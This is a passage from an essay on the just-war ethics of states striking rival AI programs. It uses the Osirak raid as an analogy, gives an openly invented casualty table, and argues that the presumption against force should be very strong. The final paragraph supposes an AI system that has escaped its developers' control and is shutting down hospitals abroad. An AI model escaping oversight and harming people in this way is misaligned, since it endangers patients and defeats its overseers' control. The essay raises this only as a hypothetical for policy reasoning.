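Evidence is a separate problem. *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (Dipert, 2006) argues that the morality of preventive war depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. Expert estimates of plutonium at Osirak differed by a factor of eight, even though the experts understood plutonium well. Experts on AI disagree much more widely about whether any training run could cause a catastrophe. An intelligence agency might also mistake an ordinary commercial model for something far more dangerous.

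A strike can also make the evidence worse. Iran has accused Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. If governments thought AI inspectors were collecting information for a target list, they would have good reason to keep the inspectors out, and the world would lose the inspections that could show whether an attack was unnecessary.

China would also have to try everything else that might reasonably work. At Osirak, France could still have withheld fuel. In the Texas case, China could share its evidence publicly, ask for an independent inquiry and offer a pause that both countries could verify. China would also have to stop any equally dangerous run of its own before it could call force a last resort.

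Destroying a building would not be enough, because the company might have copies of the model elsewhere, its engineers would still know how to train another, and other American companies could continue. By Braut-Hegghammer's reasoning about advanced nuclear programs, an attack on a leading AI country would be especially likely to speed up the work. Congress would probably vote enormous sums for a secret military program, and anyone who proposed slowing down would seem to be siding with the enemy.

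Proportionality requires weighing the catastrophe China hoped to prevent against the deaths from the strike and any war that followed. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so this condition alone might rule out the attack.

Finally, someone needs the authority to decide whether to use force. The United States would veto any Security Council resolution against itself. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit", because it stops the Council from acting when great powers are in sharp conflict. The veto may protect a reckless AI program, but it would also keep the UN from authorizing a war between nuclear powers.

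### An invented calculation

The numbers in this example are made up. An AI catastrophe would kill 100 million people, and a war after the strike would kill 20 million. Each year of delay gives a 10 percent chance that researchers make the program safe or that governments agree to stop it. The calculation excludes deaths from the strike itself, which would be far fewer.

| Chance of catastrophe without a strike | Delay gained | Chance that the strike starts a war | Expected deaths prevented by the delay | Expected deaths from war | Result of striking |
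|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 years | 5% | 200,000 | 1 million | 800,000 more deaths |
| 10% | 2 years | 5% | 2 million | 1 million | 1 million fewer deaths |
| 10% | 6 months | 5% | 500,000 | 1 million | 500,000 more deaths |
| 10% | 2 years | 20% | 2 million | 4 million | 2 million more deaths |

If a strike would cause a two-year delay and carry a 5 percent chance of war, it reduces expected deaths only if the chance of catastrophe is above 5 percent. Reasonable experts could easily disagree about whether a program's risk was above that threshold.

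The second row, the only one that favors a strike, also assumes that the target doesn't respond as Iraq did. Suppose the program went underground and became more careless, so that the chance of catastrophe rose from 10 to 13 percent unless the two years solved the problem. Expected deaths from AI would then be 10.4 million with the strike and 10 million without it, so the strike would raise the expected toll even if no war followed.

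The result is very different if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. Assuming no backlash, a strike that delayed the program by two years and carried a 5 percent chance of war would then reduce expected deaths whenever the chance of catastrophe was above about one in 1,600. But almost any government could persuade itself that a rival's program carried a risk above that threshold, and several governments might decide to attack at once. Luban's worry about making war routine therefore applies especially to threats of extinction, and no government should start a war based on its own estimate of such a small probability.

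### What self-determination adds

A country whose AI program exposes others to a serious risk of catastrophe can't defend the program by appealing to self-determination. But its people still have a right to their lives, their territory and a chance to correct their government's mistake. The principle of sovereignty as responsibility could justify an inquiry or sanctions against the program, but bombing the people who live around it would need a much stronger justification.

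That claim matters even when the people never chose the program. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. If a foreign air force attacked Texas, it would kill some of them and make it much harder for the rest to persuade Congress to slow down. Saddam responded to the Osirak raid by telling his chief nuclear scientist that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel. A dictator may say that anyway, but voters in a democracy under attack would probably say it too.

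A looser rule would also be unfair to weaker countries. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when its nuclear sites were bombed. If states were allowed to attack dangerous AI programs, they would be much more likely to attack Brazil's than those of the United States or China, although the most capable models are American and Chinese. Brazilians would lose much of their protection, and the world would be only slightly safer.

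The presumption against force should therefore be very strong, but not absolute. Force could be justified if independent experts found specific evidence of an approaching catastrophe large enough to destroy other peoples, and the responsible government had refused both inspection and a mutual pause. The strike would also have to be likely to stop the program, with little risk of a wider war. The attacker would need approval from a body it didn't control, and would have to accept a review afterward and pay compensation if it turned out to be wrong. It is hard to imagine an attack on the United States or China meeting all these conditions, mainly because of the risk of nuclear war.

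The case is different if an AI system has already escaped and is shutting down hospitals abroad from servers in a country that can't stop it. Disabling those servers would be a response to harm under way. The attacked countries should first ask the host government for permission, which it would have good reason to give, having lost control of the system. With its consent, the operation would not violate its sovereignty.
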